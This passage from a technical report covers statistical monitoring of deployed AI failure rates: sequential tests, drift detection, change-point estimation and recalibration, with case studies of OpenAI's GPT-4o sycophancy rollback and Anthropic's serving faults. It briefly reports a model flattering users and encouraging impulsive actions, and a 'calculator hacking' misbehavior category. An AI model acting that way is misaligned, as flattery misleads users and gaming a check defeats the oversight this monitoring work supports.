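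PITMonitor ranks each new PIT value among all the values so far. If nothing has changed, the new value is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the shape of the distribution. PITMonitor converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1 and places it in one of 100 bins. It bets that future numbers will fall in the bins where past ones fell most often. The multiplier is 100 times the share of earlier numbers in the new number's bin, counting one imaginary number in each bin at the start.

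Because nobody knows when a change will happen, PITMonitor starts a new bet at every observation, with the stakes 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] used above for months. It doesn't have to track them separately, since the total follows a simple rule:

new total = multiplier × (old total + 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)])

It raises an alarm when the total reaches 20, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

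#### What PITMonitor can't detect

PITMonitor detects changes in calibration, so it will not flag a model that has always underestimated its failures by a constant amount. If an assistant has failed 1.8 times as often as predicted since its first day, its PIT values are uneven in the same way throughout, every rank remains equally likely, and the bets stay fair. An operator who relied on PITMonitor alone could publish the same underestimate for years. PITMonitor also doesn't distinguish deterioration from improvement, so it can raise an alarm when a model's predictions become more accurate.

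Farran lists further weaknesses. A brief change may end before enough evidence builds up. A change after a long stable period is hard to detect because the stakes have become tiny and the bins reflect the old pattern. A bet that starts at observation 100,000 must grow about 200-billion-fold to trigger an alarm by itself. The signal also fades as the new values join the history against which PITMonitor ranks later ones. The false-alarm bound assumes that PIT values are independent and keep the same distribution when nothing is wrong, an assumption that regular daily or weekly patterns could violate.

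The method as Farran tested it is poorly suited to rare failures. When an outcome can only be success or failure, the usual approach is to draw a random PIT value from the part of the scale assigned to that outcome. With a predicted failure rate of 0.001, failures occupy the top thousandth of the scale. If the rate doubles, the top one of 100 equal bins receives about 1.1% of the new PIT values instead of 1%, which is very hard to detect. The direct bet on the failure rate loses none of this signal because it concentrates on the failures.

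#### The benchmark results

Farran compared PITMonitor with seven change detectors from the Python library river, on artificial data whose pattern shifts at a known point. A neural network predicted a number and its uncertainty for each observation. Each of the 10,000 test streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after. The table gives the share of streams in which each detector found the change, followed by the average detection delay, measured in observations.

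| Detector | False alarms | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Local change that spreads in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 189 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 94.0%, 168 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 90.0%, 666 | 22.0%, 2,050 |

The other four detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams. PITMonitor's detection and false-alarm rates add up to 100%, which suggests it detected the change in every stream where it hadn't already raised a false alarm.

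ADWIN, which compares recent errors with older ones, beat PITMonitor on every measure in the table. Farran's argument for PITMonitor is that ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate applies only to these 2,500 observations and would grow as monitoring continued, while PITMonitor's 5% bound holds however long monitoring lasts. That matters for a system that will run for years, but the benchmark doesn't show how long ADWIN would take to become the worse choice.

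The comparison is also weak evidence of how well the other detectors could perform. Farran left them at the library's default settings. Four of them accept only right-or-wrong inputs, and for these Farran counted about half of all normal predictions as errors. One of the four detectors with very high false-alarm rates was the Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues identify as the CUSUM chart under another name. With limits suited to the data, their own chart had a false-alarm rate close to the intended one. An operator should therefore test any detector on data with no change before relying on it.

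### Tests of calibration and tests of harm

Arnold and colleagues test calibration itself, so their method can detect an error that has been there from the start. They check whether PIT values are evenly spread by betting on each new value with a smooth curve fitted to the earlier ones. A one-sided version tests only for outcomes that are systematically higher than forecast, or only for ones that are lower.

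In the paper's example, a weather forecaster plans to check a new model after a year. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias, but she can't validly use an ordinary test then because the data prompted her to stop. If she waits and the bias reverses in the second half, the two biases may cancel and the full-year test may find nothing. With a betting test, she could have rejected the model as soon as the evidence passed the threshold. An operator whose O/E is 2 in one half of the year and 0.5 in the other faces a similar problem.

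Podkopaev and Ramdas ask a narrower question, which is whether a model has become harmful enough to justify action. Many changes in the inputs do no damage, and an alarm for each one would waste people's time. Their test compares two confidence limits:

alarm if lower limit on the current error rate > upper limit on the original error rate + tolerance

The operator calculates the upper limit from a labelled sample collected before release and the lower limit from the outcomes so far. The lower limit remains valid however often the operator recalculates it. The tolerance can be a number of percentage points or a proportion of the original rate. The operator can also replace both the upper limit and the tolerance with a fixed maximum.

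One experiment tested whether the error rate of an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits rose by more than 10 percentage points on distorted ones. Of the distortions, only shifting the digits consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another experiment, a classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the tolerance was a 5-point drop in how often the set contained the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently caused a larger drop.

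Tolerances of that size make sense for classifiers that are wrong several times in a hundred, but they are too large for a system that fails once in 1,000 uses. In one of their simulations, a pre-release sample of 1,000 cases left an uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points in the original error rate, which is 25 times a failure rate of 0.1%. For rare failures, the operator should use the registered prediction and its tolerance as the fixed maximum.

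The test can also react slowly to a late rise in the error rate because, when the rate may vary over time, the test tracks the average since monitoring began. If an assistant fails once per 1,000 uses for its first 100,000 uses and the rate then doubles, the average doesn't exceed the original rate by 25% until about 33,000 uses later, and the test needs still more data to confirm the increase.

Two later papers try to speed up detection. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats the task as change detection and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's test as its benchmark and aims to reduce the average time to a correct alarm while keeping the bound on false alarms.

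### Choosing a monitor

The delays for the CUSUM and the betting test in this table are for a failure rate that doubles from 0.001 to 0.002.

| Monitor | What it detects | Guarantee | Delay | Outcomes it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests at planned looks | A total count above the prediction | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm over all the looks | At least until the next look | All cases up to each look |
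| CUSUM chart | Failures more frequent than predicted, from the start or later | A long average time between false alarms | About 12,000 uses with a limit of 5.5, even after a long good record | Each case's outcome and predicted probability |
| Betting test on the failure rate | Failures more frequent than predicted | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | About 8,400 uses if the rate was wrong from the start, and much longer after a good record | Each case's outcome and predicted probability |
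| Arnold and colleagues | Any poor calibration, constant or new | The same, at the chosen level | Longer while the method is learning what to bet on | Each outcome and the full forecast |
| PITMonitor | Any change in calibration, including improvement | The same | 77 to 1,919 observations in Farran's benchmark, and longer after a long stable period | Each outcome and the full forecast |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | An average error rate above the original by more than a tolerance | The same | Shorter for larger rises, and longer after a good record | Labelled cases from before and after release |

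All these monitors need outcomes, though not for every use. An operator can grade and monitor a random 1% of an assistant's replies, but collecting the same amount of evidence then takes 100 times as many uses. Grading also has to stay consistent. If the operator switches to a grader that catches more failures, the CUSUM will change just as it would if the assistant had become worse, so the operator needs to set a new predicted rate and restart the monitor.

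The betting test is well suited to checking from the first day whether a stated failure rate is too low, because it needs no history and limits the chance of a false alarm however long it runs. A CUSUM chart run alongside it will detect a later rise sooner. PITMonitor is worth adding when the system forecasts quantities or gives varied probabilities and the operator wants to know whether those have shifted, but it can't replace either of the other two. When a chart signals, Franck and colleagues advise against simply recalibrating and continuing, because a new model version, a new setting and a new kind of input may each need a different response.

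## Telling gradual drift from an abrupt change

When a monitor signals, the operator learns that failures are more frequent than predicted, but not what changed or when. Suppose an assistant fails once in 10,000 uses overall, and one use in ten is a question about medication, which it gets wrong more often. The table shows three changes that would each double the overall failure rate. All rates are per 10,000 uses.

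| | Share of medication questions | Failure rate, other questions | Failure rate, medication questions | New kind of failure | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5 | none | 1.0 |
| Different inputs | 30% | 0.5 | 5.5 | none | 2.0 |
| Different failure rate for the same inputs | 10% | 0.5 | 15.5 | none | 2.0 |
| New kind of failure | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The new kind of failure might appear after the assistant gains the ability to order from a pharmacy and sometimes orders the wrong product.

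Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*, and a change in the outcome for the same inputs *concept shift*. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, gives an example of each. Covariate shift can occur when a diagnostic model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones, and concept shift can occur when new clinical guidelines change the correct label for the same test results.

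### Correcting for a different mix of inputs

If only the mix has changed, the operator can work out the new failure rate without waiting for new failures:

new rate = Σ (new share of each kind × past failure rate for that kind)

For the assistant, this is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5.5, or 2.0 per 10,000.

The operator can also apply the same correction case by case, weighting each past case by its kind's new share of uses divided by its old share. Suppose the assistant's record covers a million uses, with 55 failures on medication questions and 45 on other questions. The weights are 3 for medication and 0.78 for the rest, so the weighted total is 200 failures, again 2.0 per 10,000. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so the 100 real failures carry about as much information as 77 equally weighted ones. If the inputs have no natural categories, the operator can train a classifier to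 tell recent inputs from old ones and weight each past input by the classifier's rescaled odds that it is recent.

Reweighting can't help with a kind of input that is missing from the record, because there are no recorded cases to weight. It also assumes that the failure rate within each kind has stayed the same. The operator can check this assumption once new outcomes arrive. If 100,000 new uses produce about 20 failures, the new mix explains the excess. If they produce 40, the O/E is still 2 after the correction, and something else has changed too.

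A related correction applies when the outcome itself becomes more common but cases with a given outcome look the same as before, which statisticians call *label shift*. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and used at one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look alike at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the second hospital can multiply each patient's predicted odds by:

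(0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25

A predicted risk of 10% then becomes 20%, and a risk of 30% becomes 49%.

### Warnings that need no outcomes

Failures are rare and often discovered late, but an operator can examine inputs immediately. When medication questions rise from 10% to 30% of the total, a sample of 100 questions contains about 30 of them, more than six standard deviations above the old average of 10. By contrast, confirming from outcomes that the failure rate has doubled takes about 90,000 graded uses.

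Guan and colleagues describe a general method in which the operator chooses a measure of the distance between two sets of data, uses it to compare a recent window with a reference period, and investigates when the distance passes a threshold. The data can be inputs or outputs. For a classifier, useful output statistics include its average confidence, how often it gives each answer, and how stable its answers are. For an assistant, an operator might track reply length, refusals, tool errors and how often users repeat a request.

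A monitor that examines only inputs can't detect a change in the failure rate for the same inputs. In the table, the assistant that gets more medication questions wrong receives the same questions as before, so the monitor will raise alarms no more often than it did when the failure rate was lower.

Comparing a model's outputs over time sometimes helps distinguish gradual drift from an abrupt change. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and found that it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. This shows that the answers changed, but not whether they got worse. Language models can also vary from one run to the next without an update, so an operator who repeats a fixed set of questions needs to know, as a baseline, how many answers differ when the runs are an hour apart.

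Monitoring outputs for changes doesn't catch errors that arise when the facts change but the system stays the same. If regulators lower the safe dose of a drug, people may ask the same question and get the same answer as last month, but the answer is now wrong. To find the error, someone has to check the answer against the new guidance.

Warnings based on inputs also react to changes that do no harm, such as a surge in recipe requests before a holiday.

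### Monitoring disagreement between models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to separate harmful changes in the inputs from harmless ones. Their method, D3M, relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data. If those models also agree on new inputs, the training data probably settles the answer. If they disagree, there is less reason to trust the deployed model. D3M has three steps:

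1. **Train.** The developer trains a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of one fixed set of scores. The deployed model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. **Calibrate.** The developer draws a batch of inputs from data that resemble the training data but played no part in training. D3M samples 5,000 alternative sets of answers for the batch from the last layer's distribution and calculates how often each set differs from the deployed model's answers. It records the highest of these 5,000 disagreement rates. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how high the figure goes when nothing has changed.
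3. **Deploy.** The operator collects a batch of new inputs of the same size and calculates its highest disagreement rate in the same way. D3M raises an alarm if the result falls in the top 5% of the calibration figures, or whatever share the operator chose.

For example, if the highest disagreement rate was below 14% in 950 of the 1,000 calibration batches, a new batch with a rate of 19% would trigger an alarm. The operator doesn't need outcomes or the original training data at this stage, which is useful when privacy rules forbid keeping patient records.

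#### What the guarantees cover

The test is designed so that each batch has about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the inputs haven't changed. An operator who checks one batch a week should therefore expect a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the chance stays close to 5% when the inputs change without increasing disagreement, provided the training set is large enough.

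For changes that do increase disagreement, they prove that D3M will probably detect them if the batch is large enough. The required size grows in proportion to:

1 ÷ (*ξ* − 2*ε*)²

Here *ξ* is the largest increase in disagreement between the deployed model and any other model that fits the training data about as well, and *ε* is the deployed model's original error rate. If *ξ* is 10%, raising *ε* from 2% to 4% makes the required batch nine times as large, other things being equal. If *ε* is 5% or more, the formula gives no guarantee. Sometimes disagreement also increases for some models while the highest disagreement rate doesn't. D3M then detects the change hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however large the batch.

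These proofs cover classifiers with two classes and an idealised version of D3M that searches all the well-fitting models instead of sampling a few thousand. They also define harm as disagreement between models, which differs from error because the deployed model may be right and the others wrong. Nguyen and colleagues state a condition under which more disagreement would imply more errors, but no real change in the inputs can satisfy it. The condition requires disagreement to increase by at least twice the upper limit on how far the inputs have moved, while a step in the same proof implies that the increase can't exceed that limit. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to label some cases, not evidence that errors have risen.

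#### Results on hospital data

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on GEMINI, a collection of records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The task was to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, and each batch contained 200 patients.

One test of D3M used a model trained on patients admitted up to mid-2017 and applied it to each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M seldom raised an alarm, while several methods that measure only the distance between old and new inputs often did. This is the strongest result for D3M, because the changes in patients were real and an operator could safely have ignored them.

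In the other test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and replaced part of each test batch with patients over 85. As the share of older patients grew, performance fell, and D3M and every other method detected the change more often. This is unsurprising because the two groups differed so much, with a death rate of 0.82% in the younger group and 7.82% in the older one. A simple check of patients' ages would have been enough to detect the change.

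On three public benchmarks where performance was known to fall, D3M detected the change in 69% to 99% of batches of 50 inputs and in at least 99% of batches of 200. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its settings partly by how well it detected the same changes used in the test, which an operator wouldn't have in advance. They also counted only training runs whose false-alarm rate on unchanged data was below 10%.

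#### What D3M misses

D3M assumes that the correct answer for each input stays the same, so it can't detect a concept shift such as a new clinical guideline. It also compares answers rather than probabilities, so it can miss a change in the failure rate that an operator needs to know about. Among the hospital patients, the death rate was 3.60% in the second half of 2017 and later ranged from 2.95% to 4.50%. A forecast fixed at 3.60% would have had a ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) between 0.82 and 1.25, while the classifier's performance barely changed.

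The method also needs a trained last layer with a fixed set of classes. Nguyen and colleagues say it doesn't yet work for classification by prompting a language model, and it wasn't designed for systems that write free text. For a chatbot, inputs are more practical for deciding which conversations to grade first.

### Choosing the window

Once outcomes are available, the operator has to decide how many days to average over. Suppose an operator grades 10,000 uses a day, and the failure rate jumps from 1 to 5 per 10,000. Ten days later, a 90-day average covers 80 days at the old rate and 10 at the new one:

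(80 × 1 + 10 × 5) ÷ 90 = 1.44 per 10,000

The average is less than a third of the current rate and won't reach even 3 until 45 days after the jump. An average over a shorter window catches up sooner but is noisier.

| Window | Average reading ten days after the jump | Typical error from chance before the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.0 | 100% |
| 7 days | 5.0 | 38% |
| 30 days | 2.3 | 18% |
| 90 days | 1.4 | 11% |

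With a one-day window, the operator would see three or more failures on about one day in 12 even if the rate stayed at 1 per 10,000.

A long window can reveal that the failure rate has changed without accurately measuring the new rate. Ten days after the change, the 90-day window contains about 130 failures instead of the predicted 90. If the prediction were correct, the chance of seeing that many would be below 1 in 10,000. An operator could rightly conclude that the prediction was too low, but publishing 1.44 as the corrected rate would still be too low by a factor of 3.5.

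If the rate is drifting steadily, there is a best window length. An average over *W* days lags behind the current rate by about half of what the rate gained in that time, while the error from chance shrinks with the square root of *W*. Minimising the combined squared error gives:

*W* = ∛[2*r* ÷ (*v* × *s*²)]

Here *r* is the failure rate per 10,000 uses, *s* is its daily increase in the same units, and *v* is the number of uses graded per day, in tens of thousands. If the failure rate is 1 and rises by 0.01 a day, the best window is 27 days. If it rises ten times as fast, the best window is 6 days.

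When the failure rate changes abruptly, no fixed window length is best throughout. Before the jump, the operator wants the longest window possible, and afterwards one that starts at the jump.

Slow drift can go unnoticed if the operator always compares this week with last week. A failure rate that rises by 2% a week doubles in 35 weeks, but each weekly comparison shows only a 2% increase. The operator should compare each week with a fixed reference, such as the registered prediction.

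### Estimating when the rate changed

Change-point estimation finds the date that best divides the record into an earlier rate and a later one. For each possible date, the operator calculates:

score = *O*₁ log(*r*₁ ÷ *r*) + *O*₂ log(*r*₂ ÷ *r*)

*O*₁ and *O*₂ are the numbers of failures before and after the date, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the corresponding failure rates, and *r* is the rate over the whole period. The score is the logarithm of how much more probable the counts are with two rates than with one. The table shows the score for the 90-day record above.

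| Last day at the old rate | Failures up to then | Failures afterwards | Rate up to then | Rate afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 70 | 70 | 60 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 18.1 |
| Day 80 | 80 | 50 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 32.7 |
| Day 85 | 105 | 25 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 14.6 |

Day 80 has the highest score, and the rate after it is 5, the true current rate. The calculation is much less precise for smaller changes. If the rate had only doubled, day 80 would score 3.3 and day 70 1.6, too close to rule out either day.

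When an operator tests many possible change dates, the highest-scoring one will always look somewhat like a real change, even if the failure rate stayed constant. To allow for this, the operator can simulate thousands of 90-day records with a constant rate, find the highest score in each, and count how often it is at least as high as the one from the real record.

A high score doesn't prove that the failure rate changed abruptly, because two constant rates also fit a steady rise better than one does. The operator should compare how well a step and a straight line fit the data. Both records below contain 84 failures over six weeks of equal use.

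| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 21 | Step, by a factor of 15 |
| Record B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | Line, by a factor of 18 |

Each factor is the probability of the counts under the better explanation divided by their probability under the other. Both factors are only moderately large, even though these records follow a perfect step and a perfect line, and real counts would be messier. With a tenth as many failures, both factors would be about 1.3, and the counts would barely help to tell the two explanations apart. When failures are rare, a dated list of everything the developer changed is often better evidence than the shape of the curve.

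#### Adaptive windows

ADWIN, one of the detectors in Farran's benchmark, uses an adaptive window, which grows while the failure rate is stable and shrinks when it changes. After each new result, ADWIN splits the window at different points and compares the average failure rates of the older and newer parts. If they differ by more than chance is likely to produce, it discards the older part.

Two days after a jump from 1 to 5 failures a day, the record would typically contain 10 failures in the last 2 days and 80 in the 80 days before. If the rate hadn't changed, the probability of 10 or more of those 90 failures falling in the last 2 days would be below 0.0001. That is low enough to justify discarding the older data, even after dividing a 5% significance level among 80 possible splits (about 0.0006 each).

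The new estimate then depends on only 10 failures, so its 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 9.2 per 10,000. The estimate will also tend to be too high at first, because the window is most likely to shrink just after a chance cluster of failures. Under gradual drift, an adaptive window keeps some outdated results until the failure rate has changed enough to detect, so its estimate lags much like a fixed window's.

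### Why AI systems change abruptly

A medical risk score usually stays the same while patients and treatments change. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predict deaths stayed useful for more than a year, then gradually declined. In another study, the calibration of seven models that predict kidney injury worsened over nine years, while their ability to rank patients held steady.

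A language model in a commercial product also drifts, for instance as its knowledge goes out of date, but its developer changes it far more often. The developer may replace the model, rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions for every conversation), or add a tool, and any of these can change the failure rate within hours. Guan and colleagues note that an update aimed at one goal, such as speed, can lower performance on another, and that further training can make a model lose skills it had before. Faults in the servers and software that run the model can also degrade its answers, even if the model stays the same. The users can also change abruptly when a product opens to a new country or a large company adopts it. Williams and colleagues also list world events, new third-party connections, and privacy updates that alter which conversations the developer may examine.

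#### Variation within and between GPT-5 deployments

Williams and colleagues compared each category of misbehavior's week-to-week variation while one GPT-5-series model was in service with its change from one model to the next. They left out weeks with unusually little data and excluded GPT-5.4 because its data covered too little of its time in service.

For the median category, the rate varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. For categories above the 75th percentile, it varied more between adjacent deployments, and the largest changes coincided with a new model.

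Some of the variation within a deployment may consist of small abrupt changes that OpenAI made through new system prompts and other adjustments, so this isn't clear evidence that users' behavior drifts more than models differ. Separating these changes from drift would require knowing the date of every adjustment or re-running the same conversations with the old and new prompts.

Chance probably contributes as well. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5 contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If the weekly rates came from that sample, each was based on roughly 14,000 conversations. At GPT-5's rate of 7.7 per 100,000 for violence, that is about one case a week, so the weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero even if the underlying rate stayed the same. Rates averaged over a whole deployment are much less noisy.

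Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. This makes sense if usage drifts, but a shorter window contains fewer rare failures and can't reflect a change that arrives with the new model.

### What developers' own monitoring missed

#### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version's scores on fixed test sets had generally looked good before release. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided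 to release the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Detection took about three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

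OpenAI believes the problem was caused by a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. Because approval ratings can rise with flattery, more A/B data of that sort might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. OpenAI lacked a count of sycophantic replies and a predicted rate to compare it with.

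#### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a slower and more confusing problem that summer. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces it to three separate faults in the systems that run Claude.

| Fault | Start | First fix or rollback | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
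| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai text in English answers | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable next word | About 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | About 9 and 17 days |

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect the jump to that day's change.

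Anthropic's tests didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

An overall rate can hide a fault like this. Suppose Claude normally fails once in 1,000 requests and ten times as often on the wrong servers (Anthropic published no such figures). With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall O/E is only 1.07, and an operator would need about 1.2 million graded requests to have a good chance of detecting the fault. With 16% affected, the O/E is 2.4. If the operator had counted failures separately for each group of servers, the affected group would have had an O/E of 10 from the first day. About 350 graded requests from that group would probably have been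 enough to detect the fault, and at 0.8% of traffic the group would receive that many in roughly 44,000 requests overall.

The failures were also concentrated among certain users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message, so a per-request failure rate would have understated how many people were affected.

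The end of a fault can be as hard to date as its beginning. In a status notice that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic described the routing fault as resolved on 4 September. Anthropic later reported that the fix was still rolling out after that date, reaching all of its own platform by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. An operator who measured the repaired system from 4 September could have included requests that the fault still affected.

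Anthropic has since said that it will run quality tests continuously on its live systems and has developed tests that better distinguish working software from broken software. Both should help with serving faults. However, continuous testing would not have revealed the sycophancy in OpenAI's model unless one of the tests had measured it.

### When the prediction is a word

Some predictions about AI systems are too vague for any of these methods. Anthropic, for example, uses words to rate the *alignment risk* of its new models, which is broadly the risk of harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions. *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi's commentary on that model's release, quotes its rating as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, calls the risk very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet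 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties and says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had assessed as very low. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5.

The change from "very low" to "low" could reflect a sudden increase in risk or a gradual one that crossed a boundary. The earlier cards make a gradual increase plausible, because they describe the risk as rising while the label stayed the same. The commentary on Opus 4.8 argues that risk is rising because models' capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for aligning them, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. That fits the statistics of rare failures, since a clean record from weaker models provides little evidence about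 a stronger one. But without a failure rate, an exposure and a definition of failure for each model, nobody can calculate an O/E for "very low" or say how much higher "low" is.

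## Recalibrating the estimate and checking the correction

A developer who learns that a predicted failure rate was too low can either remove the cause of the extra failures or raise the prediction. If a software fault caused them, the developer should fix the fault, because a raised prediction would be too high once the software was repaired. Recalibration is for the error that remains when the system works as intended but still fails more often than predicted.

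### Four corrections

The simplest correction multiplies the predicted rate by the ratio of observed to expected failures (O/E). The other corrections need more data but fix errors that a single multiplier can't. The formulas below use odds, defined as *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*.

| Correction | Formula | Fault it repairs | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the rate | new rate = O/E × old rate | A single rate that is too low | The total count |
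| Shift the log-odds | new odds = *δ* × old odds | Case-by-case probabilities that are all too low | The total count and each case's prediction |
| Shift and stretch the log-odds | new odds = *δ* × (old odds)^*γ* | Probabilities that are also too extreme, or not extreme enough | Failures among low-risk and high-risk cases |
| Refit the predictor | A new model | Risks in the wrong order, because some inputs have become more dangerous than others | Many failures of each important kind |

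Multiplying predicted risks by an O/E of 1.8 works for a risk of 0.1%, which becomes 0.18%, but it turns a risk of 60% into an impossible 108%. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 instead turns 60% into 73%. In general, the correction multiplies the odds by a factor *δ*, which adds log *δ* to every prediction's log-odds. The developer chooses *δ* so that the corrected probabilities add up to the number of failures observed. This *δ* is almost the same as O/E when failures are rare, and larger than O/E when many tasks are risky.

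Neither correction would have helped with the coding agent whose safe-looking tasks failed more often than predicted and whose risky ones failed less often, leaving its overall O/E at exactly 1. Stretching does help, because with *δ* at about 0.35 and *γ* at about 0.67, the expected failures in the three risk groups change from 40, 60 and 100 to about 80, 60 and 60, matching the observed counts.

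Franck and colleagues fitted the same formula to an image classifier's scores on 10,000 test pictures and got a *δ* of 0.89 and a *γ* of 0.17. These values turn a score of 99.9% into a probability of about 74%. They advise fitting *δ* and *γ* on data not used to train the model.

The first three corrections don't change how the cases rank by risk. If an agent has become much worse at changing databases and better at everything else, no value of *δ* or *γ* will move the database tasks up the ranking. The developer has to give those tasks their own correction or refit the predictor. If the forecast comes from a simulation, refitting means rebuilding the simulated environment.

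Few developers will have enough failures to refit anything, and with 18 failures even a plain O/E has a typical error of about 24%.

### Shrinking a correction that rests on few failures

Developers tend to correct a prediction just after a high count, and such counts exaggerate the error. Suppose 10 failures are expected and the true rate is 1.3 times the prediction. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a count of 16 or more is significant. Counts that high average 17.9, so a developer who corrects only after a significant result will typically multiply the prediction by about 1.8 instead of 1.3.

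*Shrinkage* reduces this error by moving the correction part of the way back towards 1:

correction = (*a* + *O*) ÷ (*a* + *E*)

*O* and *E* are the observed and expected counts, and *a* sets how strongly the correction is pulled toward 1. If 12 failures were expected and 20 occurred, the plain O/E is 1.67. With *a* = 10, the correction is (20 + 10) ÷ (12 + 10), or 1.36. Its 95% interval is 0.92 to 1.89, which includes 1, so the original prediction could still have been right.

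The formula is the gamma updating rule for rare failure rates, with expected failures in place of exposures. It is also a weighted average of the observed O/E and 1, with a weight of *E* ÷ (*a* + *E*) on the O/E. In the example that weight is 55%. With 1,200 failures expected and 2,000 observed, the weight would be 99% and the correction would be 1.66.

#### Choosing *a*

The right value of *a* depends on how far the developer's forecasts usually miss for reasons other than chance. If the true ratios vary around 1 with variance *v*, then *a* = 1/*v*. Chance adds about 1/*E* to the variance of the observed ratios, so the developer has to subtract that amount to get *v*.

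For example, suppose a developer has a set of past forecasts, each with 20 expected failures, and their O/Es have a variance of 0.15 around 1. Chance explains 1/20, or 0.05. The remaining 0.10 gives an *a* of 1/0.10, or 10.

| *a* | Typical error of past forecasts, apart from chance | Correction when 12 were expected and 20 occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 63% | 1.55 |
| 10 | 32% | 1.36 |
| 50 | 14% | 1.13 |

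A developer with a good forecasting record therefore changes the prediction less in response to the same 20 failures. A developer with no record has little basis for a large *a* and should probably use a small one.

#### Sharing information between categories

If most of a developer's forecasts have been too low, a new category's forecast is probably too low as well, and shrinking its correction towards 1 would be a mistake. The developer can shrink towards the average ratio *m* of similar categories instead:

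correction = (*a* + *O*) ÷ (*a*/*m* + *E*)

With *m* = 1.4 and *a* = 10, the category with 12 expected and 20 observed failures gets a correction of 1.57. The formula improves on the plain O/E ratio more in sparse categories. Where one failure was expected and none occurred, the plain ratio would cut the predicted rate to zero, whereas the formula multiplies it by 1.23.

Pooling categories to estimate corrections makes sense only when their errors are likely to have a common cause. Calculator hacking had an O/E of about 21 for GPT-5.4, mostly because of the simulated environment. Averaging that ratio with those for harassment and hate would raise the corrections for both because of a software problem that may not affect either.

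### Testing a correction on the next release

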